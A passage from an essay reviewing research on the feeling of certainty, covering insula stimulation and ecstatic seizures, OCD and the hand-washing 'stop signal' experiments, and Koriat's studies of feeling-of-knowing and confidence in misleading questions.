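Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, give a better idea of what stimulating the insula usually does. At Stanford, they stimulated it in 50 patients and accepted a response only if it recurred at the same site, grew with the current, and did not occur when they pretended to stimulate. In the anterior insula, only 32% of sites produced any sensation. Emotional responses came from 11 sites in five patients and were mostly anxiety and nervousness. *The origin of pleasant sensations*, another stimulation study, found a similar imbalance, with 13 stimulations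 that felt pleasant, in nine patients, and 111 that produced negative emotions.

Gschwind and Picard suggest that an electrode affects too little tissue, perhaps a few cubic millimetres, to produce an ecstatic aura, which may need a large part of the anterior insula. This could well be true, but it also makes failures to produce an aura easy to explain away. Current also spreads along the brain's connections, so a sensation that follows stimulation of the insula may depend on activity elsewhere.

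Some ecstatic seizures also begin far from the insula. Roodakker, Ezra and colleagues (2020), in *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus*, describe a Swedish man with a benign growth in the hypothalamus, deep in the middle of the brain. His auras included "a feeling of hearing and understanding everything". The auras stopped after surgeons removed part of the growth in 2005 and returned in 2016. The researchers suspect that the seizures spread to the insula through existing connections, but they had no recording to show it. The dorsal anterior insula remains the best-supported site for producing the state, though the evidence comes from a few patients, many of them studied by overlapping teams.

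### Two explanations: no errors, or no surprise

Picard and her colleagues offer two explanations for how a disturbance in this region could make someone feel certain. Both start from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts incoming signals and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. The difference is called a prediction error. When the error is large, the brain revises the model behind its predictions, or the person acts to make the world fit the model better.

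On the first explanation, the seizure blocks prediction errors about the body. It would work as follows:

1. The anterior insula normally compares predicted signals from the body, such as heart rate, with the actual ones.
2. During a seizure or electrical stimulation, too many neurons there fire in step, and the region can no longer make the comparison.
3. No prediction errors come out of it, which is also what would happen if every prediction had been perfect.
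4. The insula combines signals from the body with signals from the outside world, so the person feels that the world as a whole is exactly as it should be.

The second explanation concerns surprise, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. The brain predicts how large its errors are likely to be, and surprise occurs only when an error is larger than predicted. Someone watching a thriller expects their heart rate to jump about, so a jump causes an error but no surprise. Picard and colleagues propose that the anterior insula detects surprise and then prompts systems throughout the brain, including those for hearing and speech, to revise their models. If a seizure blocks that signal, nothing seems to need revising.

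Some invented heart rates, in beats per minute, show the difference:

| | Small mismatch | Large mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted heart rate | 80 | 80 |
| Actual heart rate | 84 | 95 |
| Prediction error | 4 | 15 |
| Expected size of error | 5 | 5 |
| Surprise | None | 10 |

If the first explanation is right, the seizure removes the prediction errors, so the brain registers neither the 4 nor the 15. If the second is right, the brain may still register an error of 15, but the surprise of 10 disappears and the brain carries on as before.

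The evidence for both explanations is indirect, since none of these studies measured prediction errors or surprise during an ecstatic seizure. Picard cites a brain-imaging study in which activity in the dorsal anterior insula rose and fell with the uncertainty of what people saw, and helped explain how confident they said they were. The Stanford recordings also partly fit the second explanation, because activity at the very front of the insula increased when a rare image appeared and participants had to respond differently from usual. But when Parvizi and colleagues stimulated sites in that area, 87% produced no sensation.

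The anxiety that stimulation sometimes causes is harder to explain. If disrupting the anterior insula removes a signal that something is wrong, it ought to make people calmer. Perhaps a weak or badly placed current adds to the signal where a stronger one would block it, but that is a guess. The last step of the first explanation is also a large inference. A person whose heartbeat is exactly as predicted might well feel that nothing is wrong, but it is less obvious why he should feel that he has understood a conversation.

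If either explanation is broadly right, it favours the moderate reading of Burton. In ordinary life, prediction errors are few mainly because the predictions are good, so the resulting feeling of certainty would be informative. A seizure would produce the same feeling by blocking the error signals, whether or not the predictions were good.

### Is there a certainty module?

Burton proposes that the feeling of certainty "most likely originates within a localized area of the brain", and that direct stimulation or chemicals can trigger the feeling but conscious effort cannot. He looks for this area in the limbic system, a loosely defined group of structures involved in emotion and memory that includes the amygdala and the hippocampus. Anthony Campbell, who quotes the proposal in a 2008 review of *On Being Certain*, agrees that people can be overwhelmingly convinced of things that are false,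 but is not sure anyone will show that Burton's "certainty module" exists.

Burton was right that direct stimulation could produce such a feeling, and the patient in Geneva is probably the clearest case. Burton seems to have been less accurate about the location in the brain. Doctors also stimulated the patient's amygdala and hippocampus, and neither produced the ecstatic state. However, some researchers group the anterior insula with the limbic structures, so how wrong Burton was depends on which structures count as limbic.

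The claim about conscious effort holds up, with a small qualification. Gschwind and Picard mention patients who could bring on an ecstatic seizure by thinking about earlier ones or about particular memories. These patients chose what to think about, but the seizure produced the feeling of certainty.

Campbell's doubt still seems justified. A module for certainty would be a part of the brain dedicated to producing that feeling, but the insula has many other functions. Stimulating it can cause pain, warmth, tingling, tastes, nausea or anxiety, depending on the spot. Picard also disagrees with Burton that this area normally generates certainty, as other systems generate hunger. In Picard's explanations, it generates signals of error or surprise, and people feel certain when those signals stop, so certainty would have no source of its own.

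### Drugs and delusions

The psychologist William James gave the best-known description of such states in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He thought mystical experiences had four marks: people can't put them into words, they feel like knowledge of deep truths, they don't last, and they happen without any act of will. He called the second mark their "noetic quality". James had experienced it himself on nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. While intoxicated, he wrote pages of what seemed profound insights, but when sober he found them to be drivel.

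Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin can have a similar effect. In a study Picard cites, ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon, increased blood flow in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain compared with a placebo. Picard thinks drug experiences are less pure than ecstatic seizures, because doses high enough to cause them usually also distort vision. That makes it harder to know which changes in the brain accompany the certainty.

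People draw different conclusions from the feeling. One of Picard's patients, an atheist physicist, became a Christian after his seizures. Some agnostic patients told her only that they could now understand how such an experience might lead someone to faith. The feeling seems to come with little definite content, and people interpret it with the ideas they already have.

Delusions are different because the certainty belongs to a particular belief. People with Cotard's delusion are convinced that they are dead or that some of their organs are missing. Burton describes a patient who agreed that his heart was beating but did not accept that this showed he was alive. Delusions come with certainty in part by definition, because one of the criteria psychiatrists use to call a belief delusional is that the person keeps it despite the evidence. A brief silencing of error signals would not explain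 why Cotard's delusion can last for weeks, or why it attaches to one belief and not others, so similar feelings of certainty may have different causes.

### Certainty without evidence

The Geneva patient is a very clear example of separability. He had solved no problem and learned nothing new, yet a current he could not detect made everything seem simple. This is stronger evidence than the "kite" demonstration, in which readers had a correct answer in front of them.

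The conviction that "everything is connected" is a less clear example of false certainty, because nobody can show whether it is right or wrong. Someone could have checked the 17-year-old's sudden understanding by asking him to explain the solution, but Picard doesn't report that anyone did. Cotard's delusion is a better example of certainty about a plainly false belief.

This evidence doesn't show how often people are right when they feel certain in everyday life. Pressing on a closed eye produces flashes of light, which proves that people can see light when there is none, but it doesn't measure how well they see with their eyes open. Seizures and electrodes similarly replace whatever normally causes the feeling of certainty. The episodes are also brief. A person with one 30-second aura a day spends about 0.05% of their waking hours in that state, so even if every belief they held during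 it were false, their certainty could be either an excellent guide or a poor one the rest of the time.

Stimulation could in principle reveal more if doctors asked a patient who responds to it a series of factual questions, with and without the current, and recorded a confidence rating for each answer. If the current raised every rating by the same amount, the patient would become overconfident but would still give higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones. If it pushed every rating to 100%, as a complete absence of doubt suggests, the ratings would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones (a sensitivity of 0.5), and the strong reading would be true of that patient for those few seconds. This experiment would be difficult because few patients respond and each stimulation lasts only about three seconds.

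## Compulsive washing: the evidence without the feeling

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often have evidence that something is true but don't feel certain of it, whereas people having an ecstatic seizure feel certain without any new evidence. For example, a man with OCD locks his front door, tries the handle and sees that it doesn't move, but doesn't feel sure the door is locked, so he tries the handle again.

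Obsessions are unwelcome thoughts that keep returning, and compulsions are acts that a person feels driven to repeat, most often checking and washing. Szechtman and Woody (2004), in *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation*, estimate that 1% to 2% of people have OCD at some time in their lives. Most of them recognise that their behaviour is excessive, unlike people with Cotard's delusion, who are convinced of something false. A compulsive washer can usually see that his hands look clean, so he is aware of the evidence, whereas people with blindsight respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

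The psychologist Graham Reed asked more than 60 patients what a compulsion felt like. Only 4% stressed the power of the urge. Another 16% described being stuck, like the patient who said, "I can't convince myself that I've finished what I'm doing." Reed concluded that such people "lack something to make them stop", and Szechtman and Woody built their theory on this idea. But 70% of the patients blamed weak willpower, which is not the same as a missing feeling, so the interviews support this idea only indirectly.

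### Why washing needs a stop signal

Szechtman and Woody propose that people and other animals have a motivational system that responds to possible dangers, such as germs or a hidden predator. It switches on easily and fades slowly, because a false alarm does much less harm than one failure to prepare. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the success of a precaution is "a non-event", as Woody and Szechtman (2013) write in *A biological security motivation system for potential threats*. A meal ends hunger, but no comparable event ends the search for a predator, since failing to see one doesn't prove that it has gone.

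An animal that looks around and sees no predator gains some evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a predator is nearby, and that each look has a 50% chance of revealing one that is there. After one look that finds nothing, the chance that a predator is nearby falls to about 5%. After four looks it is 0.7%, and after ten it is 0.011%. It never reaches zero, and nothing in the surroundings shows when the animal has looked enough.

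Szechtman and Woody think the brain has to supply its own stop signal, which they call yedasentience, from the Hebrew for "knowing" and the Latin for "to feel". A hint of danger switches on a system that causes anxiety, which leads to washing or checking. The action then produces yedasentience, which shuts the system down. Similarly, a very thirsty person stops wanting water after a few minutes of drinking, long before the body has absorbed it. Szechtman and Woody propose that in OCD the signal is absent or too weak, so the washing continues.

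Szechtman and Woody's theory conflicts with Picard's account of ecstatic seizures, in which people feel certain when signals of error or surprise stop. Szechtman and Woody insist that an absence of anxiety is not yedasentience, just as an absence of thirst is not the feeling of having drunk enough. If they are right, at least one kind of certainty has its own source and doesn't arise just because other signals stop.

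It may also seem odd that the feeling comes from washing and not from evidence of safety. Woody and Szechtman mention an earlier experiment by their group in which clear information that there was no threat did little to calm people once the system was active, but washing their hands did. Someone who unknowingly washed in contaminated water might therefore feel just as satisfied as someone who used clean water. The feeling would still be a fair guide most of the time, because washing usually cleans people's hands.

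The theory seems more convincing for germs, which nobody can see, than for locks, since one look can show whether a door is locked. Szechtman and Woody, however, think it applies most clearly to checking.

### The hypnosis experiment

If a missing stop signal causes compulsive washing, then blocking the signal in healthy people should make them wash for longer. Woody, Lewis and colleagues (2005), in *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*, tried to block it with hypnosis. In pilot studies, they had people put their hands in a noxious mixture containing wet dirt and warned them of serious illness, but the participants did not believe that a university hospital would expose them to that risk. The researchers relied on imagination instead.

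They recruited 149 people, many of them students, who had scored either high (91 people) or low (58) on a test of how readily they respond to hypnotic suggestions. Each person washed their hands once, to give a baseline, and then went through a standard hypnotic induction. The experimenter asked some participants to imagine touching something disgusting and possibly contaminated, such as vomit or dirty toilet water, and asked the others to imagine something relaxing, such as reading a book. She then told some people in each group that washing would not give them the usual feeling of satisfaction, and told the rest that it would. Finally, the participants washed their hands for as long as they liked while a camera above the sink recorded them.

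People who had imagined contamination washed for 31.1 seconds on average, compared with 21.5 seconds for those who had imagined relaxing. Blocking satisfaction made a significant difference only for highly hypnotisable people who had imagined contamination, who washed for about 20 seconds longer as a result.

Both the low group and the high group were told, in the same words, that washing wouldn't feel satisfying. People told this might guess that the experimenter expects a long wash, and comply. If that explained the result, the low group should have washed for longer too, but the suggestion had almost no effect on them. They also reported about as much satisfaction as usual, whereas the high group reported less.

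This control is imperfect because people who resist hypnotic suggestions may also be less willing to play along. The highly hypnotisable people who imagined relaxing provide a second check. They also heard that washing would not satisfy them but did not wash for longer, which they probably would have done if they had merely wanted to please the experimenter.

Woody and colleagues excluded three people from the analysis because they had washed for four to about five minutes, when the next longest time was 72 seconds. The experimenter had to stop two of them. All three had imagined contamination and heard the suggestion meant to block satisfaction, and they seemed anxious and uncomfortable at the sink. Their behaviour looked more like OCD than anyone else's in the study. But one of them was in the low group, on whom the suggestion should not have worked, and the theory does not readily explain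 that.

The experiment shows that taking away a feeling can prolong washing in people whose hands are clean, which makes the proposed mechanism plausible, but it can't show that the same thing happens in OCD. Also, the feeling removed was satisfaction, and the questionnaire did not measure how sure participants were that their hands were clean.

### Tests with patients

*When Too Much Is Not Enough* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2012) compared 57 patients whose main compulsion was washing with 57 people who had no known mental disorder. Each participant spent two minutes moving one hand around in a bin of wet nappies, dry nappies or plastic-foam beads. The researchers measured alarm by how regular the heartbeat was. It normally speeds up and slows with each breath, but becomes more regular when a person is on guard.

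Wet nappies alarmed both groups, and the patients' initial reaction was no stronger than the controls'. After everyone had washed for up to 30 seconds, the controls had calmed down but the patients were still on guard. The participants then washed again for as long as they wanted. The patients took much longer, and afterwards their heartbeat no longer differed significantly from the controls', but they were still less satisfied with their washing.

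This supports the claim that satisfaction is more than an absence of alarm, which counts somewhat against extending Picard's account to every kind of certainty. But it fits poorly with another part of Szechtman and Woody's theory, that the feeling shuts the system down, because here the patients' bodies settled and they stopped washing without the full feeling. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the stop signal has an immediate part and a delayed part, much as a stomach full of water suppresses hunger only for a while. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

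In a second experiment, washing calmed 13 patients with checking compulsions about as well as it calmed 15 controls. With so few people, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. If the result holds up, the fault is specific to what the patient worries about, and someone who can't feel sure that a door is locked may still feel sure that their hands are clean.

### Other explanations

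Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz (2005), in *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?*, object that the theory rests on a selective reading of the research, leaves many features of OCD unexplained, and makes some predictions that nobody could refute. They also argue that patients' episodes start too easily, because patients react to too many things as threats. Woody and Szechtman (2005) reply in *Motivation, Time Course, and Heterogeneity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* with the example of a person who inspected some equipment and then went back to it three times in one evening, first on foot, then by bus and finally by taxi. This could be one episode that did not stop or several separate ones, and they suggest checking whether the unease persists between the trips to tell which. The later finding that patients react normally to wet nappies suggests that the problem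 is with stopping, at least for washers.

Woody and Szechtman concede that the theory does not cover some of what doctors call OCD, such as having a tune stuck in one's head. They also correct the proportion of patients who have compulsions without obsessions from 51%, the figure in their original paper, to 5% or less.

Other psychologists think that patients demand too much evidence. Those with an inflated sense of responsibility believe that any harm would be their fault. *Manifestation of Incompleteness in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* describes how they need more proof that a task is complete, both from outside, such as the click of a lock, and from their own feeling that the door is locked properly. People who can't tolerate uncertainty would have a similar problem. In the predator example, an animal that accepts a 1% risk can stop after four looks, but one that insists on a risk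 below 0.01% needs eleven. The feeling of certainty could work normally in such a person but take longer to appear.

A 1971 experiment that Szechtman and Woody describe fits this explanation rather well. People with obsessional symptoms detected a tone as well as others did, but they asked for more repeats when they were allowed to hear a trial again before answering. A tone is not a threat, so a fault in a system for handling danger would not predict this. Szechtman and Woody reply that a general problem with decisions should disrupt all kinds of everyday tasks, while most patients' doubts are about safety.

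A third explanation is that patients have a feeling but cannot read it. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* (Schmidt, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) reviews a model by Nira Liberman and Reuven Dar in which people with OCD have poor access to their internal states, including feelings, preferences and the position of their bodies. They rely on substitutes that are easier to observe, such as rules and rituals. A washer who can't tell whether he feels clean might count to a fixed number instead. In support, the review cites studies in which people tried to produce a certain level of muscle tension. Those with OCD relied too much on a visual display of the tension.

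Other researchers think patients watch their own actions too closely and that this makes them less secure. This view implies that treatment should get patients to monitor themselves less, whereas the opposing view implies training them to do it better. Woody and Szechtman accept a finding that repeated checking makes people less sure of their memory, so the lack of certainty may be partly a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

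Scientific American's *An Inner Look into the Minds and Brains of People with OCD* reports on computer modelling which suggests that patients learn about their surroundings but don't use that information to guide their actions. If so, the missing feeling of certainty may not be the main problem, and restoring it might not be enough to stop the washing.

### Certainty as a circuit breaker

Burton thinks everyone needs a feeling that ends deliberation. In *Acknowledging uncertainty to empower decision-making*, an essay he wrote for HSBC, he imagines someone who escapes a charging lion by climbing a tree. When another lion charges, someone relying on reason alone could always find a further doubt about whether a tree is the best choice. A strong feeling of being right stops what Burton calls the "yes, but". A magazine review reprinted on Burton's page for the book calls this feeling a "circuit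 breaker", and the philosopher John Campbell, in a comment on the same page, says its function is to stop reasoning from running on forever.

OCD is probably the best evidence for this idea, since it resembles what we would expect if the circuit breaker failed. But the fit is not exact. The person in Burton's example hasn't yet decided what to do, whereas many washers have already concluded that more washing is pointless and still feel the urge to continue. Burton's circuit breaker also seems to be general, while the patients with checking compulsions responded normally to washing.

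A stop signal can be useful without being accurate. A timer that ended every wash after 20 seconds would prevent endless washing without indicating whether the hands were clean, so a useful stop signal is compatible with the strong reading of Burton. But the healthy participants in the hypnosis experiment washed for about ten seconds longer when they imagined contamination. This fits the moderate reading better, because whatever made them stop depended partly on how dirty their hands seemed.

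### Feeling finished and feeling right

Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century English writer, felt he had to touch every post in a street and step exactly in the centre of every paving stone. If he thought he had got one wrong, he went back while his friends waited. He seems to have lacked a feeling that the action was complete, though he did not obviously doubt any belief about the world. Schmidt and colleagues note that many people with OCD have this sense of incompleteness, and that it is at least partly independent of some of the beliefs psychologists associate with the disorder.

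Feeling finished is probably not the same as feeling right. Certainty that a door is locked can be correct or mistaken, but whether someone has washed enough depends on how much risk they are willing to accept. In the Macmillan chapter, Burton describes the moment of understanding a hard equation as an "all-clear signal", which would describe yedasentience equally well. But a signal to stop worrying about germs and a sense of having understood an equation might come from different processes, and only the second is clearly about whether a thought is correct.

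The experiments don't separate believing that one's hands are clean from feeling that they are. Hinds and colleagues asked participants how contaminated they felt, and the ratings fell less after washing in patients than in controls, but feeling contaminated is not the same as believing that one's hands are dirty. A washer might put the chance that his hands are clean at 99% and still not feel that they are, and researchers who recorded only the percentage would count him as sure.

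## Questions people cannot answer but feel they know

Unlike a compulsive washer, who has the evidence but lacks the feeling of knowing, someone with a name on the tip of the tongue has the feeling but can't produce the name. This state puzzles psychologists because the person seems to know what is in their memory without being able to retrieve it. People can also tell that they don't know something without searching for it. In an example from Koriat (1995), people asked "What is the phone number of Woody Allen's parents?" can reply at once that they have no idea.

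Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has studied such feelings since the 1970s. His experiments suggest that these feelings come from clues that are usually reliable but can also make people more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

### Hart's test

In the 1960s the psychologist J. T. Hart found a way to check whether people who feel that they know something really do. His method has three steps:

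1. A person tries to answer a question from memory.
2. If they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the answer among several choices. This is a feeling-of-knowing judgment.
3. They take the multiple-choice test.

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, in which people predicted fairly accurately whether they would recognise answers they could not recall. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give an example of a recognition question in which the choices were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. The people had no answer in mind to assess, so they must have been picking up something else about their memory. If the feeling of knowing were unrelated to what they remembered, they would have recognised answers as often without it as with it.

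In a larger experiment, *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions and asked them to rate their chances of picking the right answer out of four. When students had left a question blank but had a relatively strong feeling of knowing, they later chose correctly 64.1% of the time, compared with 43.5% when the feeling was weaker and 25% expected from guessing. They were poorly calibrated, having predicted 91.9% success on the questions with the stronger feeling. But the feeling still had some sensitivity to whether they would choose correctly, which the strong reading of Burton rules out.

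### Reading memory or guessing about it

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this "direct-access" view to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk so that nobody has to open them to check that they exist. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. It would easily explain why feelings of knowing are often accurate, but it would not easily explain why they are sometimes mistaken.

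The main alternative is that people infer what they know from clues, usually without noticing, and one clue is how familiar the question seems. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people two-digit addition and multiplication problems, some of them repeatedly. People had 850 milliseconds after seeing each problem to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. Some later problems used a familiar pair of numbers with a different operator, such as a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign. People tended to choose retrieval for these too, although they had never learned the answers. We would expect this mistake if the feeling of knowing depends on having seen the numbers before, but not if it comes from an internal monitor.

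Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, also separated the feeling of knowing from recall. They used pairs of words in which the first word was the cue for the second. When people had already seen the cue in an unrelated task, they felt more strongly that they knew the second word, but they recalled it no more often. Coming up with the second word themselves, instead of reading it, improved people's recall without strengthening their feeling that they knew it.

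Koriat proposed a further clue, accessibility: how much comes to mind during the search and how easily. Someone trying to remember a name may recall its first letter, its rhythm or the person's face. On this account, these fragments strengthen the feeling of knowing whether or not they are correct, because the person has no separate way to check them.

### Four letters

Koriat tested the idea on 30 students. They saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string they spent 18 seconds naming the colours of words on a screen, then reported any letters they could remember. They earned a point for every correct letter but nothing on that trial if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then rated their chance of recognising the string among eight options and tried to pick it out.

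| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average rating (0 to 100) | Strings recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The more letters students reported, the stronger their feeling of knowing, and recognition mostly improved too. Koriat then compared trials on which students had reported the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. More wrong letters went with a stronger feeling in 19 of 20 comparisons, and with worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two trials, a student reported four letters, all wrong, and the two ratings averaged 90. Both students had given the string from the previous trial. They had a real memory from the wrong occasion, much like the Challenger students who remembered watching television.

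The feeling still predicted recognition well, because 88.8% of the letters that students reported were correct. Someone who can't tell correct fragments from incorrect ones will do fairly well by counting them all if nearly all are correct.

The familiarity and accessibility explanations are compatible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first, and that the amount that comes to mind matters later, if the question seems familiar enough for people to search for an answer. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, apply similar reasoning to the tip-of-the-tongue state. They think people fail to recall the word because they can't retrieve its sound pattern, but feel that they are about to recall it because of a familiar cue and related information.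 If so, the feeling doesn't require any knowledge of the missing word, which largely resolves the puzzle.

The wording of the question should then matter a good deal, and it does. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 62 definitions to 56 people and found that some definitions were fairly consistently more likely than others to leave people with a word on the tip of their tongue.

### When the wrong things come to mind

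If the feeling of knowing depends on clues and not on the answer, it should fail on questions that bring mostly wrong things to mind. Koriat included many of these among his 95 questions. Fourteen students named someone as the first Roman emperor, and none of them named Augustus. Only six gave an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all six correctly said Zimmerman.

Koriat separated the 52 questions that drew mostly correct answers from the 37 misleading ones that drew mostly wrong answers, and looked at the students who had left each question blank. The correlation between their feeling of knowing and later recognition of the answer was 0.50 for the first group of questions and −0.05 for the misleading ones. Students with a strong feeling of knowing about a misleading question predicted they would recognize the answer 91.8% of the time, but did so 36.3% of the time.

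He then gave 30 other students five seconds per question to rate their chances of later picking the right answer from two. This time he used misleading and ordinary questions that had prompted about the same number of answers in the first experiment, and added some that prompted hardly any.

| Question | Average prediction | Correct choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 73.3% |
| Misleading | 76.4% | 43.9% |
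| Few answers come to mind | 58.7% | 45.1% |

The students felt just as sure about misleading questions as about ordinary ones. Among the misleading questions, a stronger feeling went with slightly worse recognition (a correlation of −0.18, compared with 0.31 for ordinary questions). The five-second limit also weakens the earlier defence of the strong reading, that ratings come from reasoning about the task, because it left little time for reasoning and the feeling still predicted recognition on ordinary questions.

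### A vote among considerations

In the cases so far, the person had no answer. Koriat's later work deals with confidence in an answer someone has just chosen, and it grew out of an odd result from 1975. He had shown people pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as *tuun* and *luk*, and asked which word meant "deep" and which "shallow". They did a little better than chance. More surprisingly, they were right 54% of the time when they called their choice a wild guess and 66% of the time when they thought it reasonably likely to be right. It was hard to explain how people could tell their good guesses from their bad ones in a language they didn't know, such as Yoruba.

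A year later he added many pairs that most people matched wrongly. On those, people were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Whatever made a match attractive to most people also seemed to make them confident in it. In the first study, the match most people found attractive had usually been correct.

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) offers a possible explanation. A person facing two possible answers brings to mind a few considerations, which may be facts, associations, images or hunches. Each favours one of the answers, and the person chooses the answer that more of them favour. The larger the majority, the more confident the person feels. People with similar experience draw on roughly the same pool of considerations, but each recalls a different few, and the same person may recall different ones tomorrow.

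Take the question of whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney, which is bigger and more famous, and that each person draws seven. The chances of each result are then as follows:

| Vote | Chooses Sydney | Chooses Canberra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 0 | 8.2% | 0.02% |
| 6 to 1 | 24.7% | 0.4% |
| 5 to 2 | 31.8% | 2.5% |
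| 4 to 3 | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| Total | 87.4% | 12.6% |

About 33% of people choose Sydney by a vote of at least six to one, while only 0.4% choose Canberra by that margin. Those who choose Sydney average 5.2 considerations in favor of their answer, and those who choose Canberra average 4.3. People who get the question right will therefore tend to be less sure than people who get it wrong. The figures would be the same if Sydney were the capital and the pool were unchanged, because the truth affects the calculation only by influencing what is in the pool.

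Koriat chose seven considerations per question as a rough guess. When he asked people to list their reasons, they gave about three per question, but he assumes that many considerations are hard to put into words. The model also gives every consideration the same weight, although having lived in Canberra should count for more than most other considerations when someone is asked to name Australia's capital.

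### Confidence follows the popular answer

*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) reports the most direct test. Forty-one students answered 105 two-choice questions, such as which actress played Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat again included many questions that he expected to mislead people. He then sorted the questions by whether at least 28 students had agreed on an answer.

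| | Most chose the right answer | No clear majority | Most chose the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 35 | 57 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Average confidence | 77.8% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy | 0.47 | 0.04 | −0.24 |

On the 13 misleading questions, students were overconfident by about 46 percentage points. Of the 39 students whose answers allowed a comparison, 29 were more confident when wrong than when right. Students who knew more in general showed the same pattern as those who knew less.

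The reversal was modest, though. On the misleading questions, average confidence was about 70% in wrong answers and 65.5% in right ones. Koriat also compared the misleading questions with 13 ordinary ones on which the majority was about as large. The popular answer had a 15.8-point advantage in confidence on the ordinary questions, where it was right, but only a 4.8-point advantage on the misleading ones, where it was wrong. If only popularity mattered, the two advantages should have been the same, so correctness seems to have made some difference too, perhaps because a few students knew the answer to a misleading question and were sure of it.

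Comparisons between people could also mislead if those who tend to give popular answers are more confident in general. Koriat adjusted for this and found the same pattern. He also had three students do the foreign-word task 20 times. When a student gave the answer she chose less often, her confidence was on average 2 to 6 points lower. The effect is small and the sample is tiny, but the model predicts such a drop when a person happens to draw an unusual handful of considerations that day.

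Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, review similar results from several other areas. People were more confident in the popular answer when they judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and even when they said whether they believed that a supreme being controls the universe. Nobody can check the answer about a supreme being, so that result can't show whether confidence tracks accuracy. But it suggests that people may feel surer of a belief partly because the considerations that favour it are common in their culture.

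### Ease and repetition

People can feel the result without counting votes, because a lopsided vote usually produces a quick decision and speed is easy to notice. In the 2008 experiment, students were more confident in their faster answers on all three kinds of question. They relied on speed for both ordinary and misleading questions, although faster answers were more likely to be right on the ordinary ones and more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones.

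Other experiments changed how easily an answer came to mind, which is better evidence that ease causes confidence. When psychologists showed people possible answers to general-knowledge questions in advance, those answers came to mind faster, and people were more confident in them. In another experiment, people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident than people who listed only one. Finding four reasons is harder, and that difficulty apparently affected their confidence more than the extra reasons did.

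Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and repeated statements feel truer. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or illusory truth. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino introduced it in a 1977 paper, in which students rated plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false. Koriat cites such studies as evidence that people favour an answer partly for reasons unrelated to its content. Familiarity is a reasonable clue when it comes from hearing a claim from many independent sources, because such a claim is more likely to be true than one never heard before. But hearing a claim five times from the same person makes it feel true in much the same way, while adding almost no evidence.

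### Why the choice of questions matters

Koriat (2024) concludes that confidence reflects how reliable a choice is, meaning how likely the person would be to make it again, and not directly whether it is accurate. Reliability and accuracy go together when the considerations that come to mind mostly favour the truth, so nobody has one fixed level of insight across all subjects.

The seven-consideration example shows how much this matters. Call people sure if the vote is at least six to one, and unsure if it is four to three. On a question where the popular answer is right, sure people are right 99% of the time and unsure people 70%. On a misleading question as lopsided as the Sydney one, the figures are 1% and 30%. A test that mixes the two kinds would give these results:

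| Share of misleading questions | Right when sure | Right when unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 70% |
| 10% | 89% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 1% | 30% |

The strong reading is true of these people only when exactly half the questions are misleading. Their certainty is evidence that they are right when fewer are misleading, and evidence that they are wrong when more are. The people and how they become certain are the same in every row. Koriat warns against applying the overall correlation of 0.24 from his 2008 experiment to everyday life for the same reason, since he deliberately included many misleading questions. The choice of questions is also a problem in studies of overconfidence.

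The top rows probably describe daily life better, because most of what people remember about ordinary matters is correct. But these experiments suggest that people go more badly wrong on questions that seem familiar and bring plenty to mind, most of it misleading, than on unfamiliar ones. People are often suitably hesitant about unfamiliar questions, as they were about those that brought few answers to mind. Burton's comparison with neural networks had suggested instead that certainty should be least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

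People can't tell from the feeling of certainty that a question is misleading. If they could, they would be less sure of their answers. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia could settle the question with an atlas, but asking a few friends may not help, because they have probably heard just as much about Sydney and will agree with some confidence.

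## Anagrams that make unrelated claims feel true

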